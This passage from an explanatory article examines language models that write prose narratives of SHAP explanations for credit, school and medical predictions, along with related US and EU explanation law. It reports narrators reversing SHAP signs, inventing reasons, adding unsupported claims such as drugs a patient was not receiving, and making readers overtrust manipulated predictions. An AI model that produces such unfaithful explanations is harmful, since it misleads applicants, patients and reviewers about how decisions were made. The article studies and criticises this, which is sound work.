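For example, four words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4 have a perplexity of about 4. If the third word's probability were 0.001, the perplexity would be about 12.6. According to the researchers, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy" for a small Llama 3 model.

They first tested the measure on 50 reasons from narratives, rewriting the reasons by hand to sound unreasonable. They dropped three that were statements about the data, not reasons. Perplexity rose for 42 of the remaining 47 and fell slightly for the other five. The largest fall was for a sentence about students' social lives, where either version could be true.

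They then applied it to the narratives written from inverted SHAP tables. The reasons in these narratives should have been much less plausible, but their perplexity hardly changed or even fell. The ranges cover four runs:

| Narrator | Average perplexity, ordinary tables | Change with inverted tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 to 103 | −7 to +13 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85 to 93 | −18 to −12 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 to 88 | −1 to +14 |
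| Mistral Large 2 | 74 to 85 | −16 to −4 |

For Llama and Mistral, reasons based on absurd tables were consistently less surprising, as measured by perplexity, than reasons based on real ones. The pattern was the same when a second language model calculated the perplexities.

The researchers think this is because narrators make an odd claim sound reasonable, whereas a person altering a sentence by hand just reverses its meaning. For example, if an inverted table shows that past failures improved a student's chances, the hand-altered reason might be "failing classes leads to better results". A narrator can write, more plausibly, that students who have failed before may be more motivated to catch up. The narrators also restored some of the inverted signs, and their reasons in those cases were probably the usual ones.

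He and Martens repeated the perplexity test in a pilot experiment, found only negligible differences that they couldn't interpret, and stopped using it.

Even a better version of the test would measure the wrong thing, because perplexity depends on how familiar a statement is. A familiar statement about football or school may not be the reason for a forest's prediction, and the true reason for a surprising sign may be unfamiliar, like the role of intensive care in the asthma example.

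### Over 90% of readers were convinced

In a paper first posted in September 2023, Martens and colleagues tested whether readers find such narratives convincing. They recruited lay readers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the 66 who completed the survey and passed an attention check. Each read two GPT-4 narratives about correct or incorrect predictions. In 93.2% of cases, they said the narrative was a convincing interpretation of the model's prediction.

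These readers had no SHAP values, so they couldn't check the signs, let alone the reasons. Their answers show that the narratives were plausible, not that they were faithful. The lay readers mainly criticized the narratives for covering too few features.

The researchers also surveyed 36 data scientists, who did see the SHAP values and found the narratives convincing in 77.8% of cases. Only 38.9% said the narratives made them more confident in their own understanding, but 91.7% expected the narratives to make a general audience more confident. They may be right, but that confidence is a problem if the reasons are invented.

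A further survey tested comprehension, which is stronger evidence in favour of narratives. Sixty-eight people played the role of bank employees and answered each of four questions twice, once with a SHAP plot and once with a narrative:

| Question | Correct with plot | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best summarises the decision? | 33.8% | 83.8% |
| What happens if two features change? | 48.5% | 64.7% |
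| Which statement matches the explanation? | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| Would you grant the loan? (same decision as the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

The first two differences are statistically significant, but every question was about a different applicant, so some of the difference could come from easier cases. Readers also didn't have to say which parts of a narrative came from the model and which the narrator had added, so someone could answer every question correctly and still believe an invented reason.

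### Do narratives help with a task?

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, tested whether well-written narratives improve decisions. A model made of decision trees predicted a French household's weekly electricity use, mostly from its use in the previous seven weeks. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote narratives about 60 predictions, and the same two language models then acted as readers and performed several tasks. They received the feature values and SHAP values with or without a narrative:

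| Task | Correct without narratives | Correct with narratives |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how large the prediction's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Predict how the output changes when three features change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five other weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise that a normal prediction is reliable | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| Recognise that a prediction from manipulated data is unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

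Only the last difference is statistically significant. The study was too small to rule out a modest benefit in the other tasks, but the narratives made it harder to recognise manipulated data.

The researchers altered the data so that past electricity use was unusually low in cold seasons and unusually high in warm ones. They then recalculated the predictions and SHAP values, and the narrators wrote new narratives. These described the new SHAP values as if they made sense, although the narrators presumably knew that heating uses electricity in winter.

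Lukassen and colleagues call this false reassurance. Their figures suggest that the narratives made readers more trusting in general, not worse at telling good predictions from bad ones. A narrative roughly tripled the odds that a reader would call a prediction reliable, whether the data were normal or manipulated. This extra trust did no harm with normal data, but with manipulated data it halved the share of bad predictions that readers caught.

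In another experiment, some readers received a narrative about the wrong week. They estimated the size of the error correctly in 45.8% of cases, compared with 47.9% for readers with the right narrative and 45.0% for those without one. Average confidence on a scale from 1 to 5 was 3.90 with the wrong narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.81 without any. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of a text raises confidence, whatever its content. This is possible, but the differences are small, and the increase with the wrong narrative compared with no narrative was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

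The main limitation is that the readers were language models. The researchers suspect that fluent text influences people even more easily, but they didn't test this.

### When the score itself rewards plausibility

Some automatic scores favour a plausible reason over an accurate report. Chandrasekaran, Zikos and colleagues (2026), in *NEURON*, describe a system that predicts which intensive-care patients with acute heart failure will die in hospital and writes narratives about its predictions. A second language model compared the narratives with a plain-text version of the SHAP values, on a scale from 0 to 1:

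| Criterion | SHAP text | Narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Plausibility | 0.707 | 0.852 |
| Usefulness | 0.502 | 0.823 |
| Sense-making | 0.270 | 0.793 |

The narratives scored far higher than the SHAP text on sense-making but almost the same on faithfulness. Part of the sense-making gap comes from defining sense-making as whether an explanation organises the important features into an interpretive narrative. A list of SHAP values can't score well on that. The narrator also had clinical notes, medical reference information and typical danger thresholds, none of which were in the SHAP text. The comparison therefore doesn't show that turning SHAP values into prose made them easier to understand.

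Chandrasekaran and colleagues report that, despite the extra material and strict rules in the prompt, the narratives still contained outside information that nothing in the input supported. A smaller language model sometimes wrote that patients were receiving dobutamine and dopamine, two heart drugs, when they were not.

The same study has a separate plausibility score, which compares the narrative's claims with medical thresholds and the expected direction of each feature's effect, and gives 1 for agreement and 0 for a contradiction. A narrator would therefore score higher by reversing a surprising sign to match medical knowledge than by reporting it correctly. The score can help find surprising signs that a doctor should look into, but it can't show whether a narrative describes the model correctly.

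Language models that grade narratives also make mistakes. *Explingo* (2024) reports that complex subject areas and comparative words such as "larger" led its grader to score narratives incorrectly.

### Readers can invent reasons too

Readers may supply a reason even when the narrative leaves it out. In another survey by Martens and colleagues, people saw images that a classifier had mislabelled and had to explain the mistakes in two lines. For a lighthouse labelled as a missile, one person wrote that its horizontal orientation made it look like a missile flying through clouds. The researchers knew that blurring the cloud changed the label, so the cloud did matter, but this doesn't show that the orientation did.

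This survey shows that people can easily produce such reasons when asked. It can't show how often they would do so unprompted, especially since the researchers excluded participants who dismissed the classifier's answer without explaining it.

In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022), Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues studied how people read explanations that don't include reasons. They showed 50 online workers 150 sentences from reviews, with each word coloured at random as if to show its importance to a model that judges whether a review is positive. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, which gave 7,500 ratings.

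The colour already showed the answer, but other things also influenced the ratings. Readers gave higher ratings to words with strong positive or negative meanings, perhaps because they expected those words to matter. They gave lower ratings to short words, possibly just because these have a smaller coloured area. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) found the word-length effect again with Wikipedia texts, for both random colours and real SHAP values.

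Schuff and colleagues suggest that readers fill gaps in an explanation with their own assumptions about what is plausible. Their experiment shows that readers don't always take an explanation as given, even one as simple as a colour. It measured only perceived importance, though, so it doesn't show that readers invent reasons. Still, someone who learns only that zero absences lowered a student's chances might guess that strict parents or overwork were the cause, with no better evidence than the narrator had for its unmeasured factors.

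## Should the narrative follow the SHAP value or correct it?

A bank or school that sends out narratives has four options when the sign of a SHAP value is surprising. The narrator can report the sign as the table gives it, silently correct it to fit domain knowledge, or report it and flag it as surprising. The organisation can also withhold the narrative until someone has reviewed the case or repaired the model. Silent correction is the hardest to defend, because the narrator would need to know why the sign is surprising, and the SHAP table doesn't show that. The other three options each work well in some cases and badly in others.

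### The case for each answer

The argument for reporting the sign as given is that a narrative explains one decision, and the SHAP table is the narrator's main evidence of how the model reached it. Van den Bulck and colleagues point out that people often have little else to help them understand and contest a decision. If the narrator changes a sign, those people may contest the wrong thing. He and Martens built their system on this view. When a sign in the narrative differs from the table, a critic program prompts the narrator to match the table. But a narrator that always follows the table also repeats its errors.

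The argument for correction is that readers may misunderstand a narrative that follows the SHAP value. Many people would read "lack of family support raised your chance of passing" as a claim about families, and that claim is probably false. A writer who can foresee this misreading arguably should not write the sentence.

Even so, few people seem to openly defend correcting SHAP values without telling the reader. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues, He and Martens, and Van den Bulck and colleagues have all measured sign reversals in narratives and count them as errors. Chandrasekaran and colleagues come closest to rewarding correction, with a plausibility score that favours agreement with medical knowledge, but they use the score to grade narratives and don't propose changing signs. Martin and Haufe do want domain knowledge to change explanations, but they put it into a causal diagram, which others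 can inspect, and recalculate the values from it.

Flagging a counterintuitive value requires less knowledge than correcting it. The narrator has to know what people would expect, but not why the model departs from that expectation, and the reversals suggest that language models often know what people would expect. A flag also gives someone a reason to investigate, which is how people discover hidden treatments and wrong labels. But flags can make readers distrust a sound prediction, and readers will probably ignore flags that appear too often. The narrator will also fail to flag errors that look plausible, such as the positive value for advertising in the subscription example.

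Withholding the narrative makes sense when the prediction itself may be harmful, because even a perfect description of it would not help. The pneumonia researchers of the 1990s went further and rejected their most accurate models, partly because those models might have learned patterns that no one had noticed.

The drawback is that many cases could need review. If one sign in four were surprising, and the signs were independent, a narrative about four features would contain at least one surprise 68% of the time (1 − 0.75⁴). At one sign in twenty, the figure would still be 19%. Reviewing features is more practical than reviewing cases. For example, 293 borrowers in the German Credit data have the code for a "critical account", and checking the corrected code table once settles the question for all of them.

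### When the model is right and intuition is wrong

In the hospital data described earlier, patients with 100 to 200 outpatient visits a year had a lower predicted risk of readmission, and many were on dialysis and already received regular care. Suppose the hospital refuses one of these patients home nursing, which it offers to patients with a high predicted risk.

If the narrative reports the SHAP value's sign, the patient learns that the many visits lowered the predicted risk, and can reply that dialysis doesn't replace nursing at home. A nurse who reads the same sentence will probably think of dialysis at once. The developer learns that the model has found a useful pattern and needs no repair.

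A corrected narrative would tell the patient that the visits raised the risk. The stated reason for the refusal would then be a reason for acceptance. The nurse would have no chance to recognise the pattern, and the developer would never hear about it. Flagging would take perhaps a minute of the nurse's time. Withholding the narrative for review would delay the explanation of a sound prediction, although the review would at least establish that the prediction was sound.

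### When the model has learned an artefact

Correction does the most harm when the sign reveals a fault in the model. Suppose a hospital uses the pneumonia model to decide whom to admit, and sends a patient with asthma home because the predicted risk is low. A doctor who read in a corrected narrative that asthma had raised the predicted risk would conclude that the risk was low even after accounting for the asthma, when in fact it was low partly because of the asthma.

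If the narrative keeps the SHAP value's sign, the doctor can see that something is wrong, and so can a patient who knows that chest infections are dangerous with asthma. Someone is also more likely to complain to the developer. Flagging the sentence makes it harder for a busy doctor to overlook. But the safest option is to withhold both the narrative and the prediction until someone has repaired the model, because doctors can decide on admission without the model.

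The same applies to the rejected borrower whose prompt repayments counted against the application. Whether or not that sign was an artefact, the borrower could question it only because the narrative reported it. If the narrative had listed the repayments as a strength, the borrower would have had one less ground for objecting, and the bank would have had no reason to check the sign.

### When SHAP misstates the model

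In a small example by Létoffé and colleagues, SHAP attributes the output entirely to x₂, although only changing x₁ would alter it, from 1 to 1.5. Suppose the output is a credit score and a bank rejects anyone who scores below 1.2.

A narrative that follows the table would probably leave out the most useful fact for the applicant, that a change in x₁ would have reversed the decision. A domain expert might look for a reason why x₁ doesn't matter, although it matters more than any other feature in this case.

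Correcting the narrative to match common sense could produce a true sentence here, but only by luck, because common sense about x₁ and x₂ is not evidence of how this model uses them. Flagging counterintuitive values would help only if the values looked odd, and a positive value for x₂ might look normal. A review would help only if the reviewer checked more than the SHAP table. The developer can easily do such a check by rerunning the model with one feature changed, and can give the applicant the result.

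### When the sign is noise

In the earlier example, two almost equally accurate models of mathematics grades gave reading speed opposite signs. Suppose a school retrains its model every year and gets one of these models the first year and the other the second. If narratives report the signs as given, fast readers learn that their speed helped them the first year and hurt them the second. Each statement is true of that year's model. A developer who compares them learns that the sign is unstable and can stop treating it as a finding about students.

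If the narrator corrected the sign, it would report in both years that fast reading helped. The developer would lose the evidence of instability, and the second year would seem to a teacher to confirm the first. Merely flagging the sign as surprising isn't much better, because the teacher may then look for a reason that doesn't exist. A warning that the sign changes with retraining would be more useful, but the narrator can give one only if somebody has retrained the model and supplied the results.

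For a student close to the threshold, the noise may have decided the outcome. The two models predict 0.62 and 0.58 for the same student, so a course that requires 0.60 would accept the student in one year and reject them in the other. The rejected student should know this, since it is a good reason to ask for a second look. If the prediction is far from the threshold and the unstable feature's contribution is small, it is enough to leave out one sentence instead of withholding the whole narrative.

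### Should narratives protect readers from bad advice?

The best argument for correction is that readers take a sentence about the model as advice about the world. This worry is realistic, since Ragodos and colleagues found similar mistakes in many papers by professional researchers. A parent who reads that a lack of support helped a student may well conclude that helping is pointless. On this view, a narrator that writes that a lack of support hurts misdescribes the random forest but tells the parent something true and useful.

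One problem with this argument is that the narrator cannot tell the four cases apart from the table alone. Suppose the table has this row:

| Feature | Value | Average | SHAP value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family support | 0 (no) | 0.6 | +0.04 |

The forest may have learned a real pattern in this school, where students without support do better. Someone may have swapped the codes for yes and no. The value may come from conditional SHAP and reflect other features, or its sign may flip the next time the school trains the model. The row would look the same in all of these cases, so a narrator that corrects the value is relying on the feature's name and what people usually believe about that feature.

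Correcting the narrative to match common sense also misinforms readers about the world when common sense is wrong. Suppose common sense is right about the world in 90 of 100 surprising cases, and SHAP is right about the model in all of them. Correction then gives 90 readers a true belief about the world but a false one about their own decision, and gives the other ten false beliefs about both. Reporting the SHAP value's sign, with a clear statement that it isn't advice, could give all 100 readers a true account of the decision.

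A sentence that reverses the sign of a SHAP value can also give applicants harmful advice. Most of the sign errors that Van den Bulck and colleagues found turned a favourable feature into a reason for refusal. An applicant who believes such a sentence may spend months trying to change something that was already helping their application.

A narrator allowed to use domain knowledge might also change the ranking of features, not just their signs. In the German Credit narratives, GPT-4o mini ranked the checking account first regardless of its place in the SHAP table, apparently because lenders usually care about it. It identified the most important feature correctly less often for women (65%) than for men (90%), because the checking account was actually the top feature for 38% of the women and 57% of the men.

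With the student data, the same model mentioned health in 27.9% of narratives for students in poor health, compared with 1.8% for other students. Almost half of these mentions described health as affecting the outcome. Health may affect outcomes for students in general, but the forest hadn't used it, as the prompt stated.

If the narrator also received the pass rates for students with and without support, the documentation of the codes and the results of several training runs, it could often narrow down the cause of a counterintuitive sign. It could then report what it found instead of silently changing the sign. The worry about bad advice is a good reason to word the sentence carefully, but that is a separate problem from choosing the sign.

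### Repairing the model instead of the text

Correcting the prose leaves the decision as it was. In the invented asthma example, the model that knows only whether patients have asthma predicts a 6.5% risk of death for those who do, although their risk under ordinary care would be 20%. Suppose the hospital admits everyone with a predicted risk above 10%:

| What someone changes | Predicted risk with asthma | Decision |
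|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.5% | Sent home |
| Only the narrative | 6.5% | Sent home |
| The model, by removing asthma | 10.64% | Admitted |
| The model, with a monotonic constraint | 10.64% | Admitted |
| The model, by entering the risk under ordinary care | 20% | Admitted |

Removing the feature means retraining the model without it. Every patient then gets the average risk of 10.64%, so asthma no longer lowers the predicted risk, but the prediction still doesn't reflect the danger of asthma.

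The pattern can also return through another feature. Suppose the records include inhaler use, and 80% of patients with asthma use an inhaler, compared with 5% of the others. Inhalers themselves don't affect risk in this example. A model trained on inhaler use instead of asthma predicts a risk of about 8.2% for inhaler users, and the hospital again sends most of its asthma patients home. The SHAP table now attributes the low prediction to inhaler use, which readers may find less surprising than the original sign for asthma.

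A monotonic constraint, applied during training, prevents a model's prediction from falling, or from rising, as a feature increases. If asthma cannot lower the predicted risk, the one-feature model fits the data best by predicting the same risk for everyone, so the table shows 10.64% again. In a larger model, the constraint still lets asthma raise the predicted risk if the data support it.

For a yes-or-no feature, this also determines the sign of the interventional SHAP value. Each marginal contribution compares the patient's "yes" with a mixture of "yes" and "no" while everything else stays the same, so none can be negative. This isn't guaranteed for conditional SHAP, as the earlier asthma example showed.

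Even interventional SHAP can give a numeric feature a counterintuitive value. Suppose a student's predicted risk of failing rises by 0.05 times the square of the number of past failures, which satisfies the constraint. Of the reference students, 80% have no failures and 20% have four, so the average number of failures is 0.8 and the average addition to the risk is 0.2 × 0.05 × 16 = 0.16. A student with one failure gets an addition of 0.05, so the SHAP value is 0.05 − 0.16 = −0.11. This student has more failures than average, but the feature lowers the predicted risk compared with the baseline.

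An additive model, like the one Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia data, allows a more precise repair because an expert can inspect its separate score for asthma and change only that. In the inhaler example, a model trained on both features would assign the whole effect to asthma and none to the inhaler, so a doctor could remove the pattern by changing the asthma score. With real data, the model often spreads an effect across correlated features, and the doctor might have to edit several scores. In a random forest, asthma may appear in hundreds of splits, too many to edit by hand.

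Editing still requires someone to know the right number. The 20% in the table comes from the invented example, and a real hospital that had always sent asthma patients to intensive care would have few records for estimating it.

The investigation has to come before any of these repairs, because each can make a good model worse if the surprising SHAP value reflects a real pattern. A developer who trusted the old labels in German Credit might add a constraint that a "critical account" must not lower the predicted risk. Since that code actually marks the most reliable borrowers, the constraint would stop the model from predicting a lower risk for them on that basis.

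A repaired model may also score worse on the usual tests. Held-out patients with asthma received intensive care too, so a model that predicts 20% for them will seem less accurate than one that predicts 6.5%. A developer who chooses models only by their test scores would undo the repair. After a repair, the SHAP values need to be recalculated and the narratives rewritten, and someone should review the cases of people who were turned away because of the old model.

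### What US lenders must tell a refused applicant

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for refusing credit. According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The regulation sets no fixed number, but the Bureau considers more than four unlikely to help the applicant.

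Compliance Alliance, which advises banks, quotes the commentary's rule that a lender must "disclose the actual reasons for denial", even if the applicant may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. If prompt repayment was a principal reason for a refusal, the lender must disclose it. Compliance Alliance adds that specific reasons matter most with complex algorithms, because applicants may not expect certain data to count. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references".

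A lender can silently correct an explanation without using a language model. The CFPB (2023) describes sample forms with a checklist of the reasons lenders most commonly consider and a space for others. A lender that ticks the nearest familiar reason when the real one is unusual makes the same substitution as a narrator that reverses the sign of a SHAP value.

These rules don't require a lender to mention a favourable feature, because it is not a reason for refusal. But listing it as one would make the notice inaccurate, and narrators did this in most of the sign errors described above. The notice would also be inaccurate if it named the checking account as the main reason when it wasn't, or cited a factor that the model never used.

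Lenders can avoid much of the risk by writing less. They needn't describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the CFPB's commentary accepts "length of residence" in place of "too short a period of residence". The regulation therefore gives lenders no reason to ask a narrator for causes, which it tends to invent. A lender can also withhold a doubtful narrative, as long as it still sends an accurate list of reasons.

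The 2026 changes to Regulation B apparently don't affect notices of refusal. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* lists three changes that took effect on 21 July: the rule now excludes disparate-impact claims, narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and restricts special-purpose credit programs. The abstract of the final rule, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), names the same three subjects and doesn't mention notices of refusal.

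The first change could still matter for narratives because it probably makes disparate impact harder to challenge under Regulation B. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice harms one group more than another, as when GPT-4o mini's mistake about work experience affected more women than men. Each applicant can still object to an inaccurate reason.

### What European law requires, and from when

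Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The current wording, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, except those under point 2. The list includes systems used in credit scoring, education and employment. A person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

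It is not entirely clear when Article 86 of the EU's AI Act starts to apply. A consumer manual from Austria's Sozialministerium (2025) gave the date as 2 August 2026. The *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then amended the Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. It left Article 86 unchanged but postponed other parts of the Act. The amended text, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date of application. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and most duties for such systems, don't apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027.

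The postponement doesn't cover Article 86, so it formally applies now. One could argue that it has no practical effect yet, because no Annex III system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. But Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. Lawmakers also justified the delay by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and an organisation hardly needs either to explain a decision. The amended text doesn't resolve the question.

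Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before the postponed date only if their design later changes significantly. Read literally, a bank could keep using a scoring system from 2026 for years without having to give anyone an explanation under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

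Applicants can already rely on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, when the decision is automated. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", and merely handing over an algorithm isn't enough. The description must let the person understand how the company used their data and challenge the decision.

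A narrative that reverses the sign of a SHAP value describes a principle the model did not apply, so it is hard to reconcile with this standard. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* explains that the ruling also requires the company to account for any difference between the actual result of the profiling and the result it gave the customer. That requirement concerns the result, not the direction of a feature's effect, so it would have to be extended to apply to a narrative.

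The court also suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. A SHAP value doesn't show this, as the credit score example above illustrates, but running the model again with the changed data does. A narrative that matches its SHAP table could still leave out information that the court considers useful.

The GDPR ruling may also influence how courts read Article 86. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that "meaningful" should mean the same thing in both laws. BEUC wants explanations that let people detect errors and discrimination and decide whether to complain. This is an argument against silently correcting a SHAP value, since a surprising sign may be the only visible trace of an error. However, BEUC is an advocacy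 group, and it asks the EU for guidelines because the article's wording is so open to interpretation.

The two rights are meant to complement each other. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and BEUC takes this to mean that the GDPR comes first wherever it covers a decision. Article 86 would then matter mainly when an employee makes the decision using a system's output. Under either right, an organisation can't ignore a request because the narrative is under review. It can withhold a doubtful narrative, but it still has to explain the decision another way or reconsider it.

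## How should a surprising influence be worded?

A narrative that reports a surprising sign correctly can still fail if readers dismiss the sign or take it as advice. Researchers have tried ways of explaining surprising features and studied how people react to explanations that contradict their beliefs. None of these experiments tested a sentence that flags a surprising influence in a SHAP narrative, but they suggest what such a sentence should contain.

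### Why "problems" can be a good sign in a review

The closest study is *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?* by Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), who trained classifiers to tell one-star from five-star Amazon reviews in five product categories. Each classifier was a logistic regression with one coefficient per word, so the study concerns regression coefficients on text, not SHAP values on tabular data. The word "problems" counted as evidence of a positive review, since happy customers write phrases like "no more problems", while "fit" counted as evidence of a negative one, because people rarely mention it unless a product doesn't fit.

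The researchers used BART, a much smaller language model than today's narrators, to find such words automatically. BART estimated how likely each word was to sound positive in reviews of that product category. They called a word unintuitive if this estimate contradicted the coefficient or fell between 20% and 80%.

Five participants rated each of 600 words as positive, negative or "not sure", and their ratings had a correlation of 0.91 with BART's estimates. The researchers had chosen words that ranged from obvious to unclear, which makes a high correlation easier to reach, so the figure doesn't show how well BART handles borderline cases.

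In the main experiment, each of the 300 participants saw four unintuitive words. They had to judge whether each word pointed to a positive or a negative review, describe situations in which a reviewer might use it that way, and decide whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. The correct answer to the last question was always yes, because the researchers had kept only words that the classifiers needed for their accuracy. Six groups of 50 people received different kinds of help ("better" means significantly better than without help):

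| Help | Direction correct | Direction correct and word accepted as evidence | Valid situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% | – |
| Pie chart of positive and negative reviews containing the word | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| 25 positive and 25 negative reviews | No clear difference | Better | Better |
| Common phrases from positive and negative reviews | Better | No clear difference | Better |
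| Pie chart and reviews | Better | Better | No clear difference |
| Pie chart and phrases | Better | Better | Better |

Without help, participants did no better than guessing. If all the words had clearly pointed the wrong way, participants would probably have scored well below 50%, so many of the words were probably unclear.

The pie chart improved people's judgments, but those who saw it didn't rate the system as more understandable, helpful or trustworthy than people without help did. Adding reviews or phrases to the chart improved all three ratings. Qu and colleagues warn that a chart alone can lead people to accept a feature without understanding why it matters.

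A narrative states the direction of an influence outright, but readers may still need help making sense of it. For family support, the equivalent of the pie chart would be the pass rates of students with and without support. The equivalent of the phrases would be a pattern within groups, such as the difference in pass rates appearing only among students who have never failed a class.

The experiment doesn't show that participants found the true reasons, because a plausible guess could also count as valid. A situation only had to include the word, suit a product review and match the direction the participant had chosen.

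### How readers react to signs they don't believe

*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) tested SHAP on tabular data with 153 German real estate experts. The experts used sliders to estimate how much three features, such as a balcony or the local share of Green voters, changed an apartment's price per square metre. Some then saw a model's price predictions with SHAP values for eight apartments. Afterwards, all the experts gave their estimates again.

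The researchers estimated how much of every €100 in SHAP value carried over into the experts' later beliefs:

| Confidence in earlier belief | SHAP value had the opposite sign | SHAP value had the same sign |
|---|---|---|
| Low | €34 | €45 |
| High | €15 | €45 |

Only the difference in the second row is statistically significant. Confident experts adopted as much as the others when the SHAP values matched their views, but much less when the values didn't. Most people are probably confident that family support helps students, so many will discount a plain statement that its absence helped.

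Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They suggest that managers openly discuss explanations that conflict with employees' beliefs and argue for those explanations. However, some discounting is reasonable, because someone who doesn't know how reliable a model is has grounds to trust it less when it contradicts something they know well. A good flag should therefore help readers judge whether the sign is right, not just persuade them to accept it.

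The experts also applied what they had learned where it might not hold. The SHAP values came from Frankfurt and Cologne, but the last apartment was in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market. For a district with few Green voters, experts who had seen SHAP values estimated an average price of €3,140 per square metre, while those who had seen only predictions estimated €5,141. If experts generalise this readily, a parent may well generalise from a sentence about family support.

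A surprising sign can also harm decisions. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) describes a field experiment at a European public employment service, where a model predicted who would stay unemployed for at least a year. Counsellors at three job centres saw the model's risk rating and six features chosen by SHAP, while those at three other centres saw only the rating. The model tended to treat a college education as raising the risk, but the counsellors seemed to believe it lowered the risk.

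In the 5,728 cases the model rated as high-risk, showing counsellors the features made their final assessments 3.5 percentage points less accurate when college education wasn't one of those features, and about 14 points less accurate when it was. Most of the additional loss of accuracy came from cases where counsellors overruled the model. With only six job centres, differences between centres could explain some of the effect.

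Wan and colleagues think the conflicting feature drew attention away from everything else. If so, a flag could make matters worse by drawing even more attention to that feature. They argue that the counsellors also needed to know how the model was trained and why it might link college education to unemployment, but they didn't test whether this would have helped.

Patients also want reasons. For *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026) interviewed 15 people who had tried a diabetes-risk tool. One participant saw the predicted risk rise as weight fell and would have trusted the tool more "if it did what I thought it was going to do". Another planned to look up whether weight really had that effect. The researchers recommend explaining why counterintuitive results occur and telling users when studies disagree.

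This advice is hard to follow when nobody knows the reason. The tool let users change their weight while their cholesterol and other values stayed the same, and Ngai and colleagues note that this can produce combinations unlike any in the training data. Such a combination may have caused the odd result. If so, a narrator that explained the result with a medical theory would be inventing a reason, even if the theory came from a good journal.

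Less trust doesn't always mean an explanation has failed. In experiments with biased models, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) found that people who understood the explanations better tended to trust the models less.

### Three versions of the same explanation

Suppose a student has no family support and the SHAP value for this feature is +0.04. Someone has also counted the outcomes in the training data and found that 72% of students without family support passed, compared with 66% of those with it. A narrator could write any of these:

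| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Reversed | The student gets no educational support from their family, which lowered the predicted chance of passing. |
| Invented reason | The student gets no educational support from their family. This raised the predicted chance of passing by about 4 percentage points, because students who work alone become more independent. |
| Flagged | The student gets no educational support from their family. In this model, that raised the predicted chance of passing by about 4 percentage points, which is surprising, since most people would expect the opposite. In the training data, 72% of students without family support passed, compared with 66% of those with it. Nobody has established why, and these figures don't show that support does harm. |

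The SHAP table supports only some of these statements:

| Statement | Version | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The student gets no family support | All three | Feature value in the table |
| This lowered the predicted chance | Reversed | None; contradicts the table |
| This raised the predicted chance by about 4 points | Invented reason, flagged | SHAP value in the table |
| Students who work alone become more independent | Invented reason | None |
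| Most people would expect the opposite | Flagged | Not in the table; a judgment about readers |
| 72% and 66% passed | Flagged | Not in the table; a count of the training data |
| Nobody has established why | Flagged | Not in the table; the developer has to confirm it |

The flagged version contains more statements from outside the table than the others, but someone can check each of them. The narrator can write it only if the prompt includes the pass rates and the state of the investigation. If nobody has counted the outcomes, the narrator should leave out the sentence about them.

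In the flagged version, the phrase "in this model" discourages readers from applying the sign elsewhere, as the experts did with Chemnitz. Calling the sign surprising shows that it isn't a typing error. The pass rates show that the pattern is in the data, and the last sentence keeps readers from mistaking those rates for an explanation of the pattern.

If the pass rates had pointed the other way, the narrative should report that too. Once a check has found the cause, the wording can change:

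| What the check found | Wording |
|---|---|
| The sign describes a better-than-average value | "Having no late payments counted in your favour", without a flag |
| The feature had the wrong label | The corrected label, usually without a flag |
| A real pattern with a likely explanation | "Many patients with this many visits are on dialysis and already receive regular care, which may be why" |
| The sign is unstable | "This influence changed direction when the school retrained the model" |

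### Is "paradoxically" enough?

The flagged version is about 70 words long, which is a lot for one of four features. A much shorter flag appears in He and Martens, from a narrative about diabetes. At 29, the patient was younger than average, but their age slightly raised the predicted risk. The first draft reported this correctly. The coherence agent, which edits for smoothness, suggested writing that the age "paradoxically contributed a small increase in risk", to make the counterintuitive relationship more explicit.

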